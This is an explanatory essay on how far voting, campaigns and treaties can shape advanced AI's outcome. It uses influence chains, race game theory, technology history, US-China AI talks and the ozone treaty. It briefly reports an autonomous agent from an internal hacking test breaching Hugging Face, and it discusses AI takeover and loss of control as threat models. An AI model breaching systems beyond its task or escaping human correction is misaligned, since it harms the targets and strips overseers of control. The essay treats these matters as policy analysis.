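# How Far Public Choices Shape the Outcome of Advanced AI

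## What is being asked, and how influence on an outcome is measured

Advanced AI means AI systems that match or exceed people at most intellectual work, along with the systems now approaching that level. A few companies, called frontier developers, build the most capable models of their time. Everyone else lives with what they build and has some say in it through voting, joining campaigns, sitting on assemblies, and sometimes refusing to do the work. A public choice here is a decision that people make or press for as citizens (public choice economics is a separate subject). The question is how much such choices can change whether advanced AI turns out well or badly. We need to establish which outcomes are at stake and what would count as influencing one before evidence can help answer it.

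### Good and bad outcomes

People who argue about the long-run effects of AI mostly have extreme outcomes in mind. The good extreme is unprecedented benefit that is widely shared. The philosopher William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), pictured a lasting society in which "everyone's lives are better than the very best lives today". AI could help bring this about sooner by doing research itself. In a 2022 interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said that the equivalent of thousands of years of technological progress might then fit into one lifetime.

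The same speed makes bad outcomes plausible, because enormous power could end up with one company, one country or the AI systems themselves. Loss of control means that AI systems pursue their own aims and people can no longer correct or stop them. This might or might not lead to human extinction. A company or state could also keep control of its AI and use it to hold power permanently. Some people building the technology take these outcomes seriously. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the frontier developer Anthropic, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

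In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill pointed out that an AI takeover would probably not leave the world empty, since the AI systems would go on building a civilization of their own. Calling a takeover bad for the far future therefore requires judging that civilization to be worse than a human one. MacAskill suspects that most people do judge it worse. Anyone who does has already accepted that people alive now can affect how good the future is, as well as how long it lasts.

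The bad outcomes would all be hard to undo. Lock-in is a state of affairs that has become very hard for later people to change. MacAskill warned against taking the term to mean that change is literally impossible, since a ruling group might be able to relax its control at any time but never do so. He preferred a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which a feature of society is locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have any real probability afterward.

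No past regime managed this permanently, because rulers died, their successors held other values, and institutions drifted from their founders' purposes. AI could remove those obstacles. In MacAskill's example, a dominant power writes a constitution, trains an AI system whose goal is to enforce it, gives that system authority over police and military robots, and stores copies of it in several places. As the working versions learn and change, the stored original can be used to check them for drift, so the arrangement could last indefinitely.

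### Who decides, and the situation in late 2026

No single body chooses among these futures. Frontier developers decide what to train, how to test it, when to release it and whether to let outsiders inspect it. Investors decide whether to keep funding them and on what terms. Only governments can compel a company to act without its consent. They can require licenses for models, restrict chip exports or order a shutdown. Voters elect the people who write such rules, and in some places they vote on measures directly. Consumers can cancel a subscription or move to a competitor, though a boycott has little effect on a model that a company uses only internally.

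As of December 2026, most of these decisions in the United States still rest with the developers. AP described their strongest models as solving complex, multistep problems unaided and writing their own internal code. Some of these models have attacked real systems. In July OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent (AI that carries out a long task by itself) had breached Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. The breach involved an unreleased OpenAI model and began in an internal test that prompted models to attempt advanced hacking, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026). In September six technology executives signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal and external safety audits. The White House has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire the external auditors, as Hashim,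 Irwin and Ford reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Congress has passed no comprehensive AI safety statute. Three bills would each create a regulator with the power to block dangerous models, but lawmakers have not agreed on what a final law should contain, and Trump has bristled at anything that might hinder the industry. In a September AP-NORC poll, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing "too fast".

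### From public pressure to outcome

An opinion held by 64 percent of a country may or may not change anything. Counterfactual influence is the difference between the chance of an outcome with some act and its chance without that act:

influence = P(outcome | act) − P(outcome | no act)

The subtraction matters because a good outcome that follows a campaign might have come anyway. Public pressure also rarely touches the outcome directly. It works through a chain, and each link in the chain is itself a difference between two chances:

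- **Policy link:** how much the pressure raises the chance of a policy.
- **Conduct link:** how much the policy raises the chance that developers or states behave differently.
- **Outcome link:** how much the changed behavior raises the chance of a good outcome.

The influence of the pressure is the product of the links. In an invented example, a bill has a 30 percent chance of passing with a campaign behind it and a 10 percent chance without one, so the policy link is 0.2. Developers have a 70 percent chance of changing their practice under the law and a 20 percent chance without it, so the conduct link is 0.5. The chance of a good outcome is 80 percent if they change and 70 percent if they do not, so the outcome link is 0.1.

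0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.01

Calculating the full probabilities gives the same answer. With the campaign, the chance that developers change is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.35; without it, the chance is 0.25. The chance of a good outcome is then 73.5 percent with the campaign and 72.5 percent without it, so all the campaign's participants together raise it by one percentage point. *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (Dawid, Humphreys and Musio, 2019) showed that the multiplication holds for a chain of any length.

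Since no link can exceed 1, the product cannot exceed its smallest factor. Even if the campaign were certain to pass the bill, and the bill were certain to change conduct, the influence would still be only 0.1. A political success can therefore have little influence on the outcome. The White House's legislative framework of March 2026, as AP summarized it, called on Congress to protect children, hold down electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI. Even if Congress passed all of that and developers complied fully, the chance of losing control of an AI system would probably stay about the same. Delay can also weaken a link. Most provisions of the SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues rate the strongest of the three bills now in Congress, would take effect only after 18 months, and developers could train several generations of models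 in that time.

A link can also be negative. Suppose the law leads careful developers to withdraw and careless ones to take over their work, and this change in conduct lowers the chance of a good outcome by ten percentage points. The same campaign would then lower that chance by one percentage point. Two negative links combine to produce a positive effect. For example, a clumsy campaign for a harmful bill may provoke a backlash that defeats the bill, which unintentionally does some good.

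The multiplication is valid only under conditions that often fail in politics. Public pressure must affect the outcome only through policy, but a company that fears public anger may change its practices without a law, and the multiplication omits that effect. There must also be no confounding, meaning no outside event that drives two steps of the chain at once. The Hugging Face breach looks like such an event. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced their AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Such news alarms both voters and lawmakers, so anyone who later sees that public alarm and new bills rose in the same month may credit the public for bills that the breach prompted.

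Judging a single past case is harder still, even with perfect statistics. Dawid and colleagues gave the example of a medicine that raises the share of healthy schoolchildren from one third to two thirds. Ann took it and is healthy. If the medicine helps two thirds of children and harms the rest, it certainly helped her. If it helps one third and does nothing for the others, the chance that it helped her is only one in two. The trial data fit both possibilities, so the chance could be anywhere from one half to one. The same bounds would apply if the medicine were a protest movement and Ann's health were a treaty.

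Political scientists often hope to close this gap by tracing every step between cause and effect. When all the links in a chain are alike and every intermediate step turns out as expected, the range for Ann narrows only from between 0.5 and 1 to between 0.58 and 1, however many steps there are. The range can narrow further when the links differ, but certainty is generally still impossible. In some chains, however, one failed step reduces the probability to zero. A historian with good archives can therefore sometimes show that a movement did not cause a policy, but can seldom be sure that it did.

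### Reach and leakage

The strength of the conduct and outcome links depends largely on a decision's reach, meaning the share of the relevant actors whose conduct it changes. The Kill Switch Act was prompted by the Hugging Face breach but, on a plain reading, might not cover it. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to stop their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. It applies to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, that the operator offers to others, and that earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year. An incident counts only if it occurs outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast noted that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and with an unreleased model.

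Leakage occurs when a restricted activity moves to a place or an actor that the restriction does not cover. American export rules bar the most advanced AI chips from China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company and a large customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, helped supply restricted chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive told Congress that he had been unaware of any diversion. If the allegations are true, the rule changed how some chips reached China but did not keep them out.

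If a rule stops a dangerous practice at companies responsible for 80 percent of it (its reach), and half of what stops there starts up again elsewhere (leakage), the practice falls by 40 percent. If the places where it starts up again are less careful, that figure overstates the rule's benefit.

### What a change is worth over time

Changing the odds of lock-in by one percentage point is a very different achievement from changing the odds of a mild improvement by the same amount. *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) offers a way to compare them. The significance of a state of affairs is its average value per unit of time, and its persistence is how long it lasts. Its total value is the product of the two. Contingency is how much of that value depends on the decision in question, given what would otherwise have happened. *Visualizations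 of the significance - persistence - contingency framework* (Jakob, 2022) explains contingency by comparing how many years the world spends in the state of affairs with how many it would have spent in it anyway.

Suppose a campaign wins a safety law that does two units of good a year for twenty years, for a total value of 40. Without the campaign, legislators would have passed the same law five years later, with the same end date. The law would have been in force for fifteen of the twenty years anyway, so the contingent share is one quarter and the campaign's contribution is 10. The philosopher Toby Ord graphs the same idea in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, with a curve for how well humanity is doing at each moment. The value of changing course is the area between the old curve and the new one.

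The example also shows why a figure for influence needs a date. A campaign might add twenty percentage points to the chance that a law passes by 2027 without changing the chance that one passes by 2040. If the estimate for the policy link already subtracts the later law, subtracting it again under contingency would count it twice.

The largest and most doubtful claims about AI depend on how long effects persist. The effects of nearly everything people do seem to fade over centuries, and philosophers dispute whether anyone can predict effects beyond that. Forethought's essay sets three conditions for a lasting influence: the effect could easily have failed to occur, it endures for a meaningful fraction of civilization's whole span, and it changes the expected value of the future in a predictable direction. MacAskill thinks events in the next few decades could meet all three, since lock-in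 would make whatever values happened to prevail at the time last longer. The effects of extinction would also persist.

People earn little credit or blame for a persistent outcome if it was not very contingent, meaning that it would probably have happened without them. About twelve thousand years ago, hunters permanently wiped out the glyptodonts, giant armored relatives of the armadillo. MacAskill guesses in *What We Owe the Future* that this extinction was not very contingent, because if those hunters had spared the last glyptodonts, another group would probably have killed them later. His opposite example is *Jane Eyre*, which nobody else would have written if Charlotte Brontë had not. People who make the race argument about AI think the technology is like the glyptodont extinction, because if one developer holds back, they expect another to build the same system soon.

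## Whether competition leaves societies a choice about technology

The race argument belongs to an older dispute over whether societies choose their technologies. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. If this holds for AI, voters and legislatures can adjust details but cannot change the technology's overall direction. The version most relevant to AI is based on competition. A society may be free to refuse a technology, but if it does, it may lose its wealth or independence to rivals that accept it.

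### Theories of technology and society

Karl Marx wrote that the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord, and the steam-mill "society with the industrial capitalist". The historian Merritt Roe Smith, in *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994), credited the remark with starting the modern debate. On a determinist reading, the equipment determines who holds power. A steam-mill needs capital, fuel and many workers in one place, so people with capital own it and everyone else works for wages.

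The economist Robert Heilbroner made a more careful version of this argument in his 1967 article *Do Machines Make History?*. He thought inventions follow a rough sequence, since different people often make the same discovery at about the same time and few inventions leap far ahead of existing knowledge. But he tied technology's power over society to a particular period, when capitalism had unleashed technical change and the public bodies that might guide it were still weak. In a later essay, he wrote of an "economic force field" that makes the path of technical change easier to explain in nineteenth-century America than in ancient China or Rome. The AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas quotes this passage in *No True Scotland*. If Heilbroner was right, stronger public bodies would give societies more choice about technology.

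The French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued in *The Technological Society* (1954) that competition leaves people little choice about technique, his term for every method adopted for its efficiency, in offices and propaganda as much as in factories. Once somebody finds a more efficient method, those who decline it lose ground to those who use it. He thought politicians were constrained too, because they depend on experts who also judge methods by their efficiency.

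Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker studied how people design particular objects and came to nearly the opposite view, known as the social construction of technology. In a 1984 article, they traced the development of the bicycle through the late nineteenth century. Athletic young men admired the high-wheeled model as fast and daring, while many women and older riders thought it dangerous because it threw people over the handlebars. Pinch and Bijker argued that technical merit could not explain which design won, because the groups disagreed about what counted as merit. Competition still helped to settle the matter, since racing cyclists laughed at air-filled tires, first used to reduce vibration, until riders who used them started winning. According to Smith, historians who look closely at where technologies come from mostly agree with Pinch and Bijker, and regard technologies as social products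 that democracies can control.

Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power and a contributor to Smith's volume, argued that how much a society can shape a technological system depends on the system's age. A young system is easy to shape. As it grows, it acquires factories, trained engineers, investors and customers that depend on it continuing. Hughes called this momentum. A mature system shapes its surroundings more than they shape it, although a large enough shock can still change its direction.

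In his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Langdon Winner argued that some technologies practically require a certain kind of authority. A country that keeps atomic bombs needs a strict chain of command to control them, however democratic it is otherwise. A country that chooses the weapon therefore also accepts part of a political order, and it has a real choice only before it acquires the weapon.

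David Collingridge, also writing in 1980, explained why societies so often miss that moment. Early in a technology's life, they could change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, the technology is entrenched and changing it is slow and expensive. He advised societies to prefer technologies whose mistakes show up quickly and are easy to correct, rather than rely on better forecasting, which he did not think would solve this "Collingridge dilemma". AI fits that advice poorly, because a hidden fault in a model may not show until the model is powerful, and a loss of control might be impossible to correct.

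### Competition as the mechanism

These writers are partly answering different questions. The political scientist Allan Dafoe treats technological determinism as a family of claims that vary in how far they say technology develops independently of what anyone wants, and how strongly they say it shapes social life. Ellul made strong claims on both counts. Winner made a strong claim about the effects of certain technologies but insisted that people could reject them. Pinch and Bijker denied that design follows a logic of its own. Dafoe argues that much of the remaining disagreement comes from the scale at which people study technology. A historian who follows a few designers for ten years sees choices everywhere, while one who compares continents over centuries sees the same technologies spread almost regardless of what people chose.

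Dafoe also proposed a mechanism that could produce the large-scale pattern without giving machines any will of their own. He called it military–economic adaptationism, and it works roughly as follows:

1. Societies differ in the technologies they use and in the institutions built around them.
2. Some of these combinations produce more wealth or more military power.
3. Societies with the stronger combinations expand, and their rivals copy them, submit to them or disappear.
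4. After enough rounds, the combinations that remain are the ones that win contests, whether or not anybody preferred them.

The mechanism requires strong competition and a technology that gives a real advantage. Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns restricted firearms for some 250 years, though historians dispute how strictly. This was safe while the country was at peace and largely closed to foreigners, but not after American warships arrived in 1853. Dafoe regards his mechanism as a special case of a wider theory, in which many kinds of pressure can select among technologies. If selection depends mostly on voters' approval or professional reputation, the results resemble what Pinch and Bijker would expect.

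Selection fits AI imperfectly because it takes many contestants and many rounds, whereas a handful of companies and two leading states are competing over AI, on a scale of years. These competitors can also learn from one another without any of them being destroyed. A government races because it expects to lose by holding back, and that expectation can change much faster than selection eliminates nations. It also depends on what rivals are likely to do, which makes the problem one for game theory.

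### The race as a game

Suppose two states, A and B, each decide whether to race toward advanced AI or hold back. Each values racing alone at 4, both holding back at 3, both racing at 2, and holding back alone at 1. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If state B holds back, state A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, and B reasons the same way, so both race and each get 2 when they could each have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not help, because a state that was certain its rival would hold back would still do better by racing.

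The table leaves out the danger that racing may pose to everyone. Let q be the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and L the loss to each state if it does. Each state then faces an expected loss of qL whenever either one races.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1 − qL, 4 − qL |
| **A races** | 4 − qL, 1 − qL | 2 − qL, 2 − qL |

Racing alone now yields 4 − qL. When qL exceeds 1, this is less than the 3 each state gets from joint restraint, so neither gains by breaking it, and joint restraint becomes an equilibrium. With a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and a loss of 20, for example, qL is 2, and a state that races alone gets 2 instead of 3. But both states racing is still an equilibrium. If B races, A faces the same expected loss whatever it does, so racing still yields one point more than holding back (0 rather than −1 in the example).

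A's choice now depends on how much it trusts B. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, restraint is A's better choice when p is greater than 1/qL. A therefore needs less trust in B when the expected loss from the race, qL, is larger. It must think B's restraint more than 80 percent likely if the expected loss is 1.25, more than 50 percent likely if it is 2, and more than 20 percent likely if it is 5.

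However, each state acts on its own estimate of the danger. If B puts qL at 0.5, B will race no matter what A does, and A's best reply is to race as well, even if A is terrified. A campaign that alarms the public in only one of the two countries may therefore have no effect on the race. Adding competitors makes collective restraint even harder. If five rivals each have an independent 90 percent chance of holding back, the chance that all five do is only 59 percent. Companies face much the same payoffs as states, including companies whose executives have called for a slower pace.

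Verification gives each side grounds for a higher p and makes cheating less rewarding. Suppose A races in secret, and B discovers this in time with probability d and starts racing too. A then gets 2 − qL if caught and 4 − qL if not, for an average of 4 − 2d − qL. Honest restraint yields 3, so cheating is worse when 2d + qL is greater than 1. If inspections catch more than half of all cheating in time, even two states that see no danger in AI could keep an agreement. A penalty on outsiders can also help by lowering the payoff from racing alone, and the ozone treaty used trade rules for this purpose.

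The model's result depends more than it seems to on the assumption that a race between two states has the same chance of catastrophe as a race run by one. If rivalry makes developers careless, two racers are more dangerous than one. Suppose the chance is 10 percent with one racer and 20 percent with two, and L is still 20. If its rival is already racing, A gets −2 by joining in and −1 by holding back, so it should hold back even though its rival does not. People who think a lead gives careful developers time to take precautions would reject those probabilities, and much of the argument over whether one country should slow down by itself is a disagreement about them.

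### The claim that AI's course is fixed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated a general form of the inevitability claim, which he called the technological completion conjecture. He proposed that humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops. The conjecture doesn't rule out such a stop, and it doesn't specify when capabilities will arrive or in what order. A society could accept it and still care whether a method for controlling AI arrives ten years before the AI that needs it or ten years after.

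*The future of AI is already written*, a 2025 essay by the founders of the startup Mechanize, goes further, arguing that AI will automate the whole economy whatever people prefer and that they can decide only whether to hurry it along. It compares humanity to a stream running down a valley, and cites discoveries that several people made independently and civilizations that developed similar institutions and tools without contact. Mechanize sells training environments to AI developers, and its stated goal is to automate all work, so it gains if people stop thinking that they could refuse. This interest doesn't refute the argument, but it is a reason to check it closely.

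Independent discovery is good evidence that a capability will not stay undiscovered for long when many people are looking for it. The evidence that separate civilizations converge on the same technologies is weaker. In *No True Scotland*, Maas argues that early societies differed more than the convergence story allows. Cahokia, for example, became a complex and dominant society in North America without a writing system. A determinist can reply that such societies were never truly technological, but Maas objects that this defense makes the theory unfalsifiable. He concedes that the strongest version of the theory counts only the developments that led to industrial takeoff, but historians still disagree about what caused the industrial revolution, so nobody can say with confidence which societies to leave out. His cases establish that there is more than one path, but they are weaker evidence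 about whether a state can decline a technology that its enemy is about to have.

### The record of restraint

Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) collects technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, although many at the time thought them inevitable. States gave up most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs they undertook or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all dropped radiological weapons that would have scattered "death dust". Edward Teller's proposed ten-gigaton bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, was never built. For centuries nobody in England pursued mechanized sawmills, because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

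Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, gives a different list in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). It covers technologies that she guesses are valuable and that people have held back over safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, geoengineering and the genetic modification of humans. She says American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. She adds that large rewards often fail to produce much effort even when nobody objects. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, and no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Grace concludes that economic forces are "feebler than commonly thought".

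Most of the weapons on Maas's list were less valuable than AI, at least to the states that dropped them. A ten-gigaton bomb adds little for a country that can already destroy any city it likes. The strep vaccine would have been worth a great deal to the public, but that does not mean it would have brought profit to a developer or power to a state. Human genetic modification is harder for determinists to explain. Grace notes that it would make countries more competitive, yet hardly any pursue it, and they have no explicit agreement to refrain. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. Still, a country that modified its children would wait decades for the benefit, whereas AI companies can sell each new model within months.

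The nuclear programs come closest to AI in strategic value, but their record is encouraging about only some of AI's dangers. Most of the states that considered the bomb went without it, though the strongest powers have it. Similar restraint with AI would reduce the danger of misuse by many small actors, which tends to grow with the number of countries that possess the technology. Loss of control is closer to a danger in which a single uncontrolled system anywhere could be catastrophic, and restraint by everyone except the two leaders would not remove it.

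Maas thinks restraint came more readily when a technology needed long development with no profitable uses along the way, when one institution owned the whole effort, or when the public disliked it. In 2022 he judged these conditions missing or weaker for AI. Public dislike now looks strong, at least in the United States, where most people say AI is developing too fast. The other two conditions still seem absent, since intermediate models earn money and several companies compete to build them.

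Maas also thinks that any such list is too short, because people forget the weapons proposals that nobody carried out, many of which left no public record. And when a state gives up a technology, later observers tend to assume that it could never have worked. Both points are plausible, but the list may also be too long. Maas acknowledges that some governments stopped for reasons a determinist would expect, such as cost, redundancy or a belief that the project would fail. Those cases show little about whether states can resist a technology they badly want.

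A better count of abandoned projects would still not show how often societies hold back from dangerous technologies. That would take a count of all the technologies that rivals wanted, thought feasible and knew to be dangerous, including the ones they built. Thirty cases of restraint out of forty would mean something very different from thirty out of four hundred, and nobody has a reliable figure for the total. The record does refute the claim that restraint never happens, but it does not show how often restraint succeeds against strong competition, which is the condition that matters for AI.

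Grace also argues that if people understood that a certain kind of AI would probably destroy its makers, they would have no more economic incentive to build it than to build any other useless machine. This is the game with a very large qL. The argument holds only to the extent that the people in charge share that estimate, and Grace recognizes that they may be mistaken or may accept a large risk for a chance at success. She also criticizes treating any delay that cannot last forever as worthless. The value of a five-year pause depends on what people do during it.

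### The talks between the United States and China

The United States and China, the two states with the most to gain from joint restraint, have begun to talk about AI. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to hold a new round of discussions on AI safety (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). The first session took place in September, within their regular trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue, with another round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026).

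Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, described more ambitious aims on November 10. He expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in control, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing testing methods would be a modest step toward verification because each side would learn how the other tests for dangers, but it would not show either side what the other is training.

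Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed not to let AI carry out major military actions without a human involved, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The written statements after the meeting did not include the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). In China's account, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, as Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). But the Chinese foreign ministry's report mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Joe Biden had reached a similar but narrower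 understanding with Xi in November 2024, about decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Even with full compliance, the understanding would govern only how armies use AI, leaving both countries free to build more powerful systems as fast as they can. Bessent said that competition had nothing to do with the understanding, and that American laboratories must keep their lead. In terms of the game, both sides are still racing, but they have agreed to warn each other about accidents.

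The next formal round of talks was due on November 27, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. It is unclear whether it took place. On November 24, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed that the two governments turn to what developers must do before releasing a system, which would bring the talks closer to the conduct that matters.

On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centers. The rules have reportedly slowed some Chinese models, but Alibaba is now training its next model on its own chips, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. Such controls may lengthen the American lead, but they also give China a reason to doubt that the United States would ever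 settle for joint restraint. On December 4, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman condemned them as a "technological iron curtain". Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

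## The ozone treaty: a global danger brought under control

Under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, countries stopped making most of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Commercial rivals gave up a profitable product, and governments agreed to the first cuts before scientists had established what was causing the worst of the damage. The protocol became the first treaty in UN history that every country ratified, according to Axios' *UN report* (2023). Its success is well documented, but it is harder to say how much of the credit belongs to the public.

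### From spray cans to a treaty

The main chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which manufacturers had used since the 1930s because they are nonflammable and nontoxic. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that CFCs were dangerous because they are so stable. CFCs drift through the lower atmosphere for decades without breaking down. Once they reach the stratosphere, ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it to a free oxygen atom, and can then react with more ozone. It can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules this way.

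This was a prediction, and nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone. American shoppers still cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, according to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). Some of that fall may have come from the recession of 1973 to 1975, and swapping a spray deodorant for a roll-on was almost no trouble. The household products company S. C. Johnson renounced CFCs in 1975, and Oregon passed the first state ban the same year. In 1978 federal regulators banned CFCs as propellants in nearly all spray cans. By then many customers had already stopped buying aerosols, so manufacturers had less reason to fight the ban.

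Ordinary people contributed more to the aerosol ban than to any later step, but the ban's reach was small. Canada, Sweden and Norway passed similar bans, while the European Community settled for a 30 percent cut in aerosol use. Refrigeration, foam and electronics manufacturing used more and more CFCs, and by the mid-1980s world production had risen most of the way back to its 1974 peak. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, had promised in 1975 to stop if credible evidence showed that CFCs were harmful. It looked for substitutes for a few years, then cut back that research around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely.

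In March 1985, governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported that the ozone over their Antarctic station was thinning sharply each spring. Before 1979, nobody had observed less than 220 Dobson units (100 units equal a layer of pure ozone one millimeter thick). The lowest reading was 194 in 1979 and 124 in 1985, according to NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026). Existing models had not predicted a loss like this, and scientists disagreed about its cause.

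American producers were more immediately worried about regulation at home. In 1984 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued the Environmental Protection Agency for failing to regulate CFCs beyond spray cans. The settlement gave the agency until late 1987 to decide. A national rule would have bound American companies but not their European competitors, and in September 1986 the industry's trade association and DuPont endorsed international limits. Some members of the Reagan administration still objected. When newspapers reported in May 1987 that Interior Secretary Donald Hodel preferred hats and sunglasses to a treaty, the ridicule helped the treaty's supporters. The Senate voted 80 to 2 for a strong agreement.

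Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the protocol in Montreal on September 16, 1987. They agreed to freeze the use of five CFCs and then halve it by 1999, with ten extra years for poorer countries. Two weeks later, scientists who had flown instruments into the ozone hole announced strong evidence that chlorine from CFCs was causing it. In March 1988 an expert panel found that ozone was also declining over populated parts of the Northern Hemisphere. DuPont had refused earlier that month to honor its 1975 promise, but now announced it would stop making CFCs. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for rich countries to 1996.

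### Who brought it about

Historians disagree about which of these events mattered most. Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, gave much of the credit to diplomacy in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) and recalled that negotiators set the ozone hole aside because nobody could yet explain it. Karen Litfin argued in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that the hole still influenced them by making it easier to argue for precaution while the science was uncertain. The political scientist Peter Haas emphasized a network of scientists and officials who shared a view of the danger and brought it into several governments.

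James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe, in *There's Money in the Air* (1997), looked at DuPont's commercial interests. CFCs had become a low-profit commodity, and a ban would create a market for expensive replacements that few companies could develop. Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), doubted that DuPont had a decisive lead in replacements and gave more weight to scientific assessments.

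Profit partly explains why DuPont preferred a treaty to a national law, but not why the company expected a national law. That expectation goes back to 1977, when the public was still worried about spray cans and Congress told the EPA to regulate any substance it could reasonably expect to endanger health by harming the ozone layer. By 1984 most people had lost interest, but the statute was still in force and an environmental group could sue under it. The public therefore influenced the treaty largely through a law passed while people were still paying attention.

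The public was also pushing the government toward something that already served the country's interests. The EPA estimated in 1988 that carrying out the treaty would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, nearly all from preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if the United States made the cuts alone, the estimated benefit was $1.4 trillion. The sums depend on how one values deaths far in the future, but the gap between benefits and costs is too wide for that to change the conclusion. The United States therefore expected to gain by cutting CFCs alone, unlike a state in the race game, which loses if only it holds back.

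### Why countries joined and stayed

China and India had weaker reasons to join because they wanted cheap refrigerators and their people faced a lower risk of skin cancer. The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that they and many other countries joined largely because of the treaty's trade rules. Members had to stop trading CFCs with countries outside the treaty and stop importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, from those countries.

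A small example shows how such a rule works. Suppose there are 101 identical countries. Joining costs a country 6, after subtracting what it gains from its own cuts. Members don't trade the controlled goods with outsiders, and each trading partner lost costs a country 0.2. Everyone benefits from other countries' cuts whether or not they join, so those benefits don't affect the choice. If *m* of the other 100 countries have joined, the payoffs are:

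joining = −6 − 0.2 × (100 − *m*)

staying out = −0.2 × *m*

| Other countries that have joined | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −26 | 0 |
| 40 | −18 | −8 |
| 65 | −13 | −13 |
| 80 | −10 | −16 |
| 100 | −6 | −20 |

Without the rule restricting trade with non-members, a country always does better by staying out. With the rule, it does better by joining once more than 65 others have joined. Full membership would then sustain itself, but no country would want to join first, so the treaty had to get past the threshold. It did so partly because rich countries had their own reasons to join. It also took effect only after at least eleven countries with two thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it, so no early member risked being nearly alone. Outsiders could believe the threat to cut off trade because carrying it out benefited members by keeping CFC production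 from moving to countries without limits.

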